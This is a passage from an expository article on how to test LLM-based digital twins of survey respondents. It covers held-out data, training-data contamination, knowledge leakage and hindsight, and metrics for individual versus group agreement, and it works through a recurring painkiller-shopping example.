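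Other failures don't come from missing facts. Participants read about a flu that kills 10 percent of the people it infects and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of the twins. The question states both risks, so the twins had no more information about them than the participants did.

### New people and new products

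Holding out Dana's own answer is not enough if the developer has everyone else's answers. If 70 percent of other shoppers buy the branded box, a program that always predicts "branded" will be right about 70 percent of the time without using any data about Dana. That accuracy may be good enough for a sales forecast, but it isn't evidence of a good twin.

In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) held out both people and products. They divided 50 Twin-2K-500 participants into 20 for development and 30 for testing, then split the 40 products in half. Their system could learn only from the development group's answers about the first 20 products. They tested it on 600 decisions by the 30 new people about the 20 new products.

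GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, predicted 57.3 percent of the first-round decisions correctly when given a person's full survey transcript. Replacing the transcript with seven relevant answers about spending and unusual brands, plus rules for applying them, raised its accuracy to 62.3 percent. Participants gave the same answer in both rounds 85 percent of the time.

An additional analysis shows that little of such a score may depend on information about the person. Deng and colleagues used the development group's decisions to train decision trees, which predict an answer from a short series of splits in the data. One tree used the seven survey answers and some product features. It predicted 65.8 percent of the second-round decisions correctly, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model. Its predictions did not change when the researchers gave each test participant someone else's survey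 answers, so all of its accuracy came from the product features. Another tree used two summary scores instead of the seven answers. Its accuracy fell from 68.5 to 65.2 percent after the swap, so the personal data added about 3 percentage points.

Any tester can run the same check by giving each twin another participant's data. If accuracy barely drops, the score is weak evidence that the twin captures anything specific to the individual.

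A developer can also use other people's answers and gain nothing. In an earlier version of their study, Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 training samples, which required some of the held-out answers. The fine-tuned model scored 69.6 percent, slightly less than GPT-4.1-mini scored with the personal data in its prompt.

### Experiments the base model may have read about

All 16 bias experiments in Twin-2K-500 come from published research, and most are classics found in many textbooks. A base model's training data probably includes their designs and results. If a group of twins reproduces an effect, the model may have predicted how these people would respond, or it may have recognized the experiment and given answers that match the published results.

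The twins' failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In one task, participants repeatedly predict which of two outcomes will come next. The best strategy is to always choose the more likely one, which only about 30 percent of people do, but every twin did. The model may be too rational to imitate people, or its training data may have included an explanation of this puzzle and its answer.

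The average result of an experiment does not reveal what a particular participant answered, so individual scores are less exposed to this kind of contamination. But Toubia and colleagues publicly released the participants' answers in 2025, including the held-out ones. A base model trained later may also have been trained on those answers, in which case they are no longer held out for any twin built from it.

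Newly written studies avoid much of this. Peng and colleagues, in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, gave people from the Twin-2K-500 panel new questions and experiments. To test decisions that depend on knowledge, a tester can similarly invent a product and a fact about it that no training text contains. A new study works best before its results go online, so the tester should record its publication date next to each model's training cutoff.

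In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used human experiments that appeared online after their models' cutoffs and also held out whole experimental designs. For example, they used bargaining games with two or three types of chips to choose what to include in their descriptions of players, then tested the simulations on games with four types. They did the same for games in which players contribute to a shared fund and games in which they request sums of money under varying payoff rules.

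Na and colleagues' score is 0 for an uninformed simulation and 100 for one that matches the results about as closely as a second human sample would. In the new bargaining games, adding a single feature, a player's tendency to propose large trades, raised the score from 40.5 to 77.5. In the shared-fund games, adding information about how sharply players cut their contributions after others behaved badly raised it from −1.0 to 65.5. Profiles from one kind of game were much less reliable in another, and sometimes gave worse results than no profile. So success on new versions of a familiar task is weak evidence of success on a different kind of task. However, the study compares groups, and the new games had different players, so it does not test whether a twin can predict the same person in both settings.

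### Leaks of knowledge

A test can hold out the decision the twin must predict and still reveal what the person knows. Twin-2K-500 includes each participant's answers to eight questions on financial literacy. Suppose Dana incorrectly answers a question about how inflation affects savings on a similar quiz, and the twin's prompt includes her answer. The twin then does not have to infer her mistake when it predicts whether she leaves her money in an account that pays less than inflation.

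This is a leak only if the tester claims that the twin can work out what Dana knows from her other data. In practice, a developer may well want to give the twin her quiz answers. To check for a leak, the tester searches the twin's data for every fact that a test decision depends on, then runs the twin with and without the quiz answers and reports both scores. Toubia and colleagues suggest a related split, in which the twin predicts the cognitive test answers from all the other data.

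The scenario itself can also reveal the fact. If a question describes both boxes as "ibuprofen, 200 mg", Dana learns from it what she did not know in the shop. Her survey answer is then closer to her informed choice than to her actual one, so a match with it is not evidence that the twin can reproduce her ignorance. To check for this, the tester can show the scenario to one group of people and only the product names to another, and ask both whether the ingredients are the same. If the first group answers correctly more often, people are learning the fact from the scenario. The base model cannot replace these groups because it already has the fact.

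Hindsight is harder to remove. Suppose that in early 2021 Dana took out a mortgage with a variable interest rate because it was cheaper than a fixed one. The training data of a base model trained in 2025 includes the sharp rise in rates in 2022, so her twin may choose the fixed rate. That differs from her actual choice. It may also differ from her informed choice, if "informed" covers only facts available in 2021, since a well-informed borrower could still have preferred the variable rate.

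Telling the model to ignore everything after the date of the decision may not be enough. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, on events such as elections, and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training cutoffs and others after. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between them.

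The later events might just have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended beyond the events, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended before them, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen in training, DeepSeek scored 0.23, slightly worse than GPT-5.1's 0.21.

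Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. More than 98 percent of the written reasoning did not mention anything after the permitted date. Models trained specifically to reason did so slightly less often than the others but had larger gaps.

A tester of twins should therefore use a base model whose training ended before the decision, or compare decisions from before and after the cutoff. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because hindsight helps the twin when people guessed right and hurts it when they guessed wrong. A more informative measure is how often the twin picks the option that turned out better when the person did not. If this happens much more often for decisions made before the cutoff than for those made after it, hindsight is the likely cause. Running two models with different cutoffs on the same decisions, as in the forecasting study, helps rule out a difference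 in difficulty between the earlier and later decisions.

### Stated preferences and past choices

After setting aside the test decisions, the developer must choose what the twin should learn from. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's descriptions of their preferences with records of their choices. Their 267 US participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. While they could still see those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They then made 13 new choices, without being told that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

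For each participant, the researchers set up two agents based on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 earlier choices, and the other received the written instructions. Participants had a reason to take the task seriously, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus.

| Basis of the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
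| 13 past choices | 74% |
| Standard economic model fitted to the past choices | 75% |

Two past choices were enough to match the participants' written instructions, if the choices came from the harder questions. The weakness of the instructions seems to come from what people write. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent following them scored 73 percent. Claude's instructions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' own.

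The advantage of past choices may be smaller in other settings. Many of the new lotteries were slightly altered versions of the old ones, so the agent with the choice data had already seen near-duplicates. The lotteries also stated every prize and probability, so no participant was missing a relevant fact. An agent that learns from Dana's shopping receipts may predict her next purchase better than one that reads "I want the cheapest tablet that works". But if she wants the agent to shop for her, the written instruction would serve her better.

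Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two agents should choose for them. The agent with past choices was more accurate for 46 percent of participants, the one with written instructions was more accurate for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56 percent of participants picked the agent that was more accurate for them, which is not significantly different from chance. Most chose an agent they expected to be at least as accurate as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. On average, those who preferred the agent with their own instructions expected it to be more accurate than the other, but it was less accurate.

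## Separating agreement with individuals from agreement with the group

Suppose 100 people with Dana's values are choosing between the two painkillers. Fifty know that the boxes contain the same ingredient and buy the store brand. The other fifty don't know this and buy the branded box. A developer builds a twin of each person, picks 50 twins at random to buy the store brand, and has the rest buy the branded box. The predicted sales are exactly right, but each twin has only a 50% chance of choosing the same box as the person it represents.

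*Individual-level agreement* is how well each twin's answers match those of the person it represents. *Aggregate agreement* is how well the twins' averages and spread match those of the group. The two can differ in several ways, as other sets of twins for the same 100 people show.

| Twins | Twins that buy the store brand (people: 50) | Correct predictions | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
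| Half assigned to each box at random | 50 | About 50 | About 0 |
| All use the base model's knowledge of the ingredient | 100 | 50 | Undefined |
| Each makes the opposite choice to its person | 50 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong about 10 people who know the fact and 10 who do not | 50 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Wrong about 15 people who do not know the fact | 65 | 85 | 0.73 |

The twins in the last row predict individuals best, but they forecast sales less accurately than the twins in the row above because all their errors favor the store brand. Knowledge leakage tends to produce such one-sided errors.

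With two options, the group's choices also limit how good or bad individual agreement can be. If a share *p* of the people and a share *q* of the twins choose the store brand, then

$$|p+q-1| \;\le\; \text{individual agreement} \;\le\; 1-|p-q|$$

When both shares are 50 percent, individual agreement can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. When both are 90 percent, agreement is at least 80 percent, even if the twins are wrong about everyone who buys the branded box. High agreement on such a lopsided decision is therefore weak evidence that the twins can tell people apart.

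### What each measure can hide

The simplest measure of agreement with individuals is the share of answers that match exactly. It counts an answer that is one point off on a seven-point scale as wrong, and a twin can score well by giving popular answers. For example, Park and colleagues tested simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Simulations that received only demographic data matched 60.4 percent of the responses, while giving everyone the most common answer to each question matches 59.3 percent.

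The accuracy formula that Toubia and colleagues used for numerical answers gives credit for near misses. It divides the mean absolute deviation (the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) by the scale's range, then subtracts the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. This measure rewards answers near the middle. If people's answers are spread evenly over the seven points, random guessing scores 0.619 on average, while always answering 4 scores 0.714 without using any information about the people.

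For a single question, a correlation across people measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, and twins can't raise it by copying the typical answer. But it doesn't measure whether the twins' answers are too high or too low overall. If knowing about the ingredient adds two points to every twin's rating of the store brand, the correlation can still be 1 even though every rating is wrong.

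A correlation across questions instead compares the pattern of one person's answers with the pattern of her twin's. Suppose Dana rates the importance of relief at 7, price at 5 and packaging at 2, and her neighbor rates them at 6, 4 and 1. If both twins answer 7, 5 and 2, both correlations are 1, even though the twins do not distinguish the two women. Twins can score well on this measure by reflecting that most people care more about relief than packaging. Peng and colleagues note that the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions, which makes its much higher figures hard to compare with their own.

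For the group, researchers compare averages and spread. One common measure of the difference in averages, Glass's Δ, divides it by the standard deviation of the people's answers, which measures how far those answers typically lie from their average:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{twins' mean} - \text{people's mean}}{\text{people's standard deviation}}$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. The ratio of the twins' standard deviation to the people's is below 1 if the twins are too alike. Neither measure would change if a tester shuffled the twins so that each person was matched with a stranger's twin. The randomly assigned twins at the painkiller shelf score perfectly on both.

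An identity connects these measures. Let *t* be a twin's answer and *h* its person's answer to the same question, with standard deviations *s<sub>t</sub>* and *s<sub>h</sub>* and correlation *r* across people. The average squared error is then

$$\overline{(t-h)^2} = (\bar{t}-\bar{h})^2 + (s_t-s_h)^2 + 2\,s_t s_h(1-r)$$

The first two terms are zero when the twins match the group's average and spread. The third depends on whether each twin resembles its own person, so matching the group does not make it zero.

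The identity also implies that the two kinds of agreement can conflict. Suppose the twins have the right average and *r* is only 0.2. If they vary as much as people do, the average squared error is 1.6 times the variance of the people's answers. If the developer shrinks the twins' spread to a fifth of the people's, the error falls to 0.96 times that variance. A developer who tunes twins with a low *r* for individual accuracy therefore has a reason to make their answers nearly identical. Park and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model to predict choices in economic games. The model had a smaller average error than their prompted simulations but gave nearly everyone the same answer.

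### The 19-study test

The largest test to use both kinds of measure is by Peng and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025, on topics such as sharing misinformation, online privacy and hiring by algorithm. They preregistered the studies, recording in advance their plans and the 164 outcomes they would measure. In total, 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. Each person's twin, based on GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions in the same experimental condition.

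The researchers compared twins that had the full personal data with twins that had less of it. In this table, accuracy gives credit for near misses, and the correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over outcomes.

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Base model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
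| Full personal data, with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random guessing by 0.119, but the base model achieves 0.105 of that without any personal data. Moving from demographic facts to full data adds 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation improves more clearly, but it is still only 0.197, which means the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The base model's correlation is above zero even without personal data because some participants saw different versions of a question.

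The preprint and InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the journal article, give the same figures for the gain over demographic profiles. The publisher's press release, which appears in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, compares the twins with demographic profiles only on correlation, so someone reading only the release could easily miss that 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

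The twins' agreement with the group was also limited. The twins' average differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes the twins' average about as reliable as the average answer of ten people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 outcomes, or 94 percent.

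The full twins' answers were closer to those of the base model without personal data than to those of the people they represented, with average distances of 17.5 and 25.2 percent of the scale. They were closest to those of twins with only demographic data, at 13.2 percent. Some of the distance between twins and people is unavoidable because people's answers vary from day to day in ways no twin can predict, but this variation does not explain why so much personal data changed the twins' answers so little.

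The personal data may contain little relevant information. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine learning program on other participants' answers to each target question. Even with the full data on 650 participants, the correlation between its predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given nobody's answers to the target question, matched the correlation of a program trained on about 180 people, but the accuracy of one trained on only about 75. So the questionnaires seem to limit any method that relies on them, but the language model also makes poor use of them when it has to give an exact answer.

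Changing the model did not help much. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. Correlations were higher for personality and cognitive skills, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer sounds more respectable.

### Better sorting without better accuracy

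Correlation and accuracy can diverge widely, as they did for a rating of how little control participants felt they had. Twins given only demographic data had a correlation with people of 0.105 and an accuracy of 0.892. Using the full personal data raised the correlation to 0.555 but the accuracy only to 0.907.

Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both people, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers miss each person by one point, so the average error is the same, but only the second pair correctly identifies who feels less in control.

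Accuracy also had little room to rise because it started at 0.892, which means the average error was 10.8 percent of the scale. The personal data reduced the error by about a seventh, to 9.3 percent.

In the two-person example, a tester could remove the error by subtracting one point from every twin's answer. To know that one point is the right correction, the tester needs answers to the same question from at least some real people. If the tester has those answers, a high correlation can be more useful than slightly better raw accuracy.

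Applying the same correction to every twin often fails when decisions depend on what a person knows. Suppose that learning about the ingredient raises a shopper's rating of the store brand from 3 to 5, half of the shoppers know about it, and every twin answers 5. Subtracting the average error of one point gives 4 for everyone. The group average is now right, but every twin is wrong, including those that were right before. The correction would have to depend on what each shopper knows.

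### Education and what people know

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suggest that the base model's training data may represent some of these groups better.

A difference in knowledge could produce the same pattern for education. Suppose 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of other shoppers know about the painkiller's ingredient. Those who know buy the store brand, and the rest buy the name brand. Twins that always use the fact would correctly predict the choices of 70 percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others. This 30-point gap in accuracy would arise even if the twins represented both groups' values perfectly.

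The published comparison doesn't show whether this happens, because it averages over all outcomes, and most of them are not tests of knowledge. A tester could measure whether each person knows the relevant fact and compare people with the same knowledge. In the invented example, the education gap then disappears, because in both groups the twins are right about everyone who knows the fact and wrong about everyone who doesn't. If a gap remained, the cause would have to be something else, such as stereotypes in the training data.

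Accuracy may also differ between groups because some groups answer less consistently. In the study by Park and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic data and 2.7 points with interviews and surveys. People's own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups, which could explain the smaller gap. However, many of the questions, which came from the General Social Survey, concern attitudes, so the result does not rule out a larger education gap on decisions that depend on facts.

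### Distortions across a whole sample

Even twins that predict individuals fairly well can misrepresent how answers vary and fit together across a population. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, first in simulations with only demographic data and then in simulations that also used each person's interview and survey answers. They report how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people the richer data closed:

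$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{demographic value} - \text{richer value}}{\text{demographic value} - \text{people's value}}$$

| Measure | Demographic data | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in means, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in steps on the scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
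| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

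The median share is 53.5 percent. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' data and their answers to the target questions raised the share to 69.3 percent. The same training with only demographic data closed 28 percent, so most of the benefit depended on rich data about each person. Neither method reduced the excess rationality.

The fourth to sixth rows concern how answers fit together. In the demographic simulations, someone's answer to one question predicts their other answers and their politics too strongly. The same distortion could affect simulated knowledge, because people's knowledge is patchy. Dana may have learned about painkillers from a pharmacist and still believe that branded flour is better. A twin that treats her as generally informed or generally uninformed would be wrong about one of the two products. Nobody appears to have measured this distortion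 for factual knowledge.

A better score on these measures does not always mean better twins. Simulations based on a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves had the weakest correlations between questions, so they scored closest to people on that measure. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, since these simulations were also the least accurate for individuals. Random errors weaken correlations, so they can improve this score without making the twins more accurate, just as random assignment reproduced the sales figures at the painkiller shelf without predicting what each person would buy.

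Park and colleagues also repeated two of Peng and colleagues' tests and got a more favorable result. Simulations given only demographic data agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the person they simulated 61 percent of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. They also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic stereotype.

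The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and added two-hour interviews. Their target questions were also closer to the personal data. They removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but estimate that the interviews still contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new products, messages and situations, which is closer to predicting an unfamiliar decision.

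### Twins as psychological measurements

Psychologists who develop a personality test check whether its questions measure the same thing in different groups of people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) applied such checks to twins. They first used six language models to build twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants and compared the twins with people on the panel's 17 held-out tasks.

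Overall accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent. Correlations between the twins' answers and people's answers were medium to large across questions for each person, but mostly below 0.30 across people for each question. In about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than the researchers would expect from random answers. The twins had apparently learned which answers are common but little about which people give them.

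Accuracy also poorly predicted whether the twins reproduced experimental effects, which are differences between averages. The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3-0324, reproduced 7 of the 16 effects, while the somewhat less accurate DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

In every task, twins tended to overestimate people who gave low answers and underestimate those who gave high ones. Zhang and Ma measure this with the slope of a line that relates the twin's error to the person's answer. The slope is negative throughout, but its sign alone proves little, because it equals

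$$r\,\frac{s_t}{s_h} - 1$$

The slope is negative whenever twins vary no more than people and correlate imperfectly with them. For example, with a correlation of 0.2 and 70 percent of people's spread, the slope is −0.86. The slope's size is more informative than its sign, since in tests of personality the slopes moved closer to zero when the twins had more of the relevant data.

Those tests used questions about the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and openness. Twins given all the available data did best, but twins given only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well. Demographic data were much less useful. The relevance of the data may therefore matter more than the amount.

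The twins' answers often grouped into roughly the same traits as people's. But comparing scores also requires each question to reflect its trait about equally strongly in both groups, a condition called *metric invariance*. No comparison between twins and people met this condition, and more than half of the questions differed significantly. If one twin scores a point higher than another on extraversion, the difference may not mean the same as it would between two people.

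Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers afterwards. One method matched the answers' overall distribution to that of a sample of real people, using random draws to break ties. This consistently lowered the correlations across people. The painkiller example shows why. If all 100 twins pick the store brand and a tester randomly switches 50 of them to the branded box, the sales figures become correct, but the switch adds no information about which shoppers know about the ingredient.

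A second method estimated the average error on each question from a sample of people and subtracted it. This nearly eliminated differences in average trait scores but had little effect on the correlations across people for each question. This is expected because subtracting the same amount from every twin's answer leaves the answers in the same order.

### Which uses need individual agreement

| Use of the twins | What must be right | Most useful measure |
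|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for next week | The share of shoppers who pick each box | Difference in means |
| Estimating how many people hold extreme views | The distribution of answers | Ratio of standard deviations and distance between distributions |
| Choosing a customer group to target | The average in each group | Difference in means within each group |
| Deciding who should receive information first | The order of individuals | Correlation across people |
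| Shopping or deciding for someone | That person's answer | Exact match, compared with simple baselines |

A retailer ordering next week's stock needs only aggregate agreement, so the randomly assigned twins would be good enough. But if the shop put up a sign about the ingredient, all 100 people would buy the store brand while the twins would still split evenly, so the twins would no longer predict even the group's purchases.

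Choosing a customer group requires knowing how groups differ, as well as the overall average. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on questions from the General Social Survey and the multi-country World Values Survey, giving them only demographic profiles. The models reproduced overall distributions reasonably well but exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67 percent in the models' answers.

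Chen and colleagues then simulated a team that used the answers to decide which group to target. The team picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. These models had only demographic data about individuals, so they were not digital twins in the narrow sense. But Peng and colleagues' full twins also stayed close to demographic predictions, so anyone who uses twins to compare groups should check each group separately.

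A pharmacy that can send only 50 leaflets about the ingredient would want them to reach shoppers who probably don't know the fact. It could send them to the 50 people whose twins buy the branded box. About 25 leaflets would reach people who don't know the fact with the randomly assigned twins, compared with 40 with the twins that are right about 80 people and wrong about equal numbers in each direction. The twins' ratings don't need to be accurate for this, as long as they put people in roughly the right order.

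A proxy needs to choose correctly for the person it represents. If it buys the wrong box for Dana, an opposite error by her neighbor's twin doesn't help her. Ranking people correctly isn't enough either, because a proxy that correctly judges that Dana wants the branded box more than her neighbor does may still wrongly buy it for both of them.

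## Designing decisions that turn on what the person knows

Measuring agreement between twins and the people they model can show how a twin handles missing facts only if some of those people lack a fact that would change their decision. A tester can design such decisions in six steps.

1. Pick a fact that can reverse a choice.
2. Confirm that people who know the fact choose differently.
3. Measure which participants know it.
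4. Collect each participant's choice.
5. Give the twin the same scenario.
6. Score the divergent cases separately.

Participants will often go through step 4 before step 3, because a question about the fact can give it away.

No published study appears to combine all six steps for twins of real individuals, though researchers have tested the parts separately. Peng and colleagues come closest with their 19 studies. They list "hyper-rationality", which includes answering with more knowledge than people have, among five distortions in their twins, but their main scores average over people who know a relevant fact and people who don't. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge with a ten-question test that sorted real chatbot users into novices, intermediates and experts, then simulated users with explicit records of which concepts they understand. However, each record is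 drawn at random to suit the level, so it doesn't copy any one participant, and the study compares group averages. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated 391 real people individually, but they tested the stances people took in discussions, not which facts they knew.

### Finding a fact that reverses the choice

The same fact can reverse a choice at one price and make no difference at another. In the model that Bronnenberg and colleagues use, a household buys the national brand if the extra value it sees in the brand is at least as large as the extra price. Let *Δv* be the extra value the person sees now, *Δv\** the extra value she would see if informed, and *Δp* the difference in price. When the fact counts against the brand, the case is divergent if

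$$\Delta v^{*} < \Delta p \le \Delta v$$

Dana thinks the brand is 40 percentage points more likely to bring her 20 dollars' worth of relief, so its extra value to her is 0.4 × 20 = 8 dollars. If she knew about the ingredient, the extra value would be zero. The actual price difference, 6 dollars, is between the two. If the difference were 9 dollars, she would buy the store brand even without knowing about the ingredient, and the tester would learn nothing about her twin's surplus knowledge from the decision. A tester who doesn't know each person's *Δv* can offer the boxes at several realistic prices.

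The tester then has to check that knowing the fact changes choices. A simple first step is to compare people who know it with people who don't. In the shopping data of Bronnenberg and colleagues, pharmacists bought national-brand headache remedies 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the average consumer. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient of all five brands in a survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy a store brand than those who could name none, holding constant income, other demographics, retail chain, local market and quarter. The researchers also dropped purchases where they had no evidence that the chain was selling both national and store brands at the time, since those shoppers may not have had a choice between the two.

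Two findings suggest that knowledge matters here, not just income or schooling. Registered nurses answered 85 percent of the ingredient questions correctly and knew far more than lawyers, who have more schooling and higher pay. Among shoppers who knew every ingredient and believed that store brands are just as safe, a college degree or a medical job made little further difference.

But a pharmacist knows many facts, and also knows which ones are relevant. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox, Coney and Ruppe (1983), who told consumers that the active ingredients were similar and found no discernible effect on what they bought. Dana might read the label, believe it, and still doubt that the store brand's factory is clean. So a gap between experts and others is a good reason to try a fact, but it does not complete step 2. The tester should tell the fact to a random half of a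 pilot group. If their choices don't change, the tester should pick another fact or add one, such as the safety rules that both factories must follow.

Written scenarios need a similar check. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short stories in which a person does not know something important. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with two possible next actions, one that fits if the person is unaware (Mary pays) and one that fits if the person knows (Mary reports the mould). The researchers kept a story only if three trained annotators all judged every part of it valid, which left 1,147 of 3,600. Anyone writing scenarios for twins can expect to discard many too. The annotators judged only what a typical person would do, so a test of twins also needs choices by the real people the twins represent.

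### Why ordinary test sets hide the problem

If a twin makes no mistakes about a person's values but always chooses as if the person knew every relevant fact, its accuracy against the person's actual choices equals the share of cases that are not divergent.

| Divergent cases in 100 decisions | Twin that always makes the informed choice | Twin that makes the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
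| 20 | 80% | 100% |
| 40 | 60% | 100% |

With 5 divergent cases, the first twin is wrong about every person whose ignorance changes their decision, yet its overall score still looks excellent. It would outscore a twin that correctly accounts for what everyone knows but misjudges ten people's tastes. Real twins make many other errors, so a loss of five points is easy to overlook.

The shopping data suggest that about 17 in 100 headache-remedy purchases are divergent, if knowledge explains the whole difference between pharmacists and the average consumer and nobody would switch towards the brand. The number is much lower for most groceries. Across 241 food and drink categories, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that being a chef lowers the probability of buying the national brand by only 2 percent on average. A random sample of supermarket purchases would therefore be almost useless for testing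 how twins handle this kind of knowledge.

The tester can raise the share of divergent cases by choosing facts that few people know, recruiting people who probably lack them and setting suitable prices. But this makes overall accuracy lower than it would be in everyday use. Suppose a twin is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases and 30 percent of divergent ones. Its overall accuracy is 66 percent if 40 percent of cases are divergent, and 87 percent if 5 percent are. A tester should report the two accuracies separately, along with the share of divergent cases in the test and, if known, in the twin's intended setting.

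### How many divergent cases are enough

If a twin matches the actual choice in a share *p* of *n* independent divergent cases, the standard error of that share, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The twin in the table matches 40 percent of the actual choices. The last column gives a 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of plausible true values that also works for small samples. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports the same kind of interval for tests of what models infer about others' knowledge.

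| Divergent cases | Matches | Standard error, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 22 | 12% to 77% |
| 20 | 8 | 11 | 22% to 61% |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 26% to 55% |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 2 | 35% to 45% |

With five cases, a researcher cannot tell a twin that almost always uses the missing fact from one that seldom does. Forty cases are enough to rule out that the twin is good, but not that it is guessing between two boxes. Ruling out guessing takes about 100 cases, at which point the upper end of the interval falls just below 50 percent. Since 17 in every 100 purchases of headache remedies are divergent cases, collecting that many requires nearly 600 purchases.

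These figures assume independent cases, but cases that involve the same fact tend to succeed or fail together. If the base model readily brings up the equivalence of painkillers, it will probably do so for Dana and for her neighbor. A standard correction gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of cases per fact and *ρ* is the correlation between cases that share a fact. For example, with a correlation of 0.2, 100 cases spread over 5 facts provide about as much information as 21 independent cases. Spread over 50 facts, they provide about as much as 83. Lee and colleagues, who compare a model's ratings of real products with its ratings of invented ones, likewise calculate uncertainty across products rather than individual answers. Another reason to use many facts is that Gu and colleagues found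 that the same model's accuracy can vary widely between types of scenario, so testing a thousand people on one fact about painkillers can give a very precise result but little evidence about decisions on mortgages.

### Measuring knowledge without teaching it

If the tester asks Dana whether the two boxes contain the same ingredient and then sends her to the shelf, she will probably look at the labels. It is safer to record the choice first and ask about the fact afterwards. The smaller drawback of this order is that someone who has just paid 6 dollars extra may be inclined to say the boxes differ. Asking in a separate session avoids both problems if it's far enough from the choice for the question to fade from memory, but close enough that the person has had little chance to learn the fact in between. Mixing the question with others about unrelated products also makes it less noticeable.

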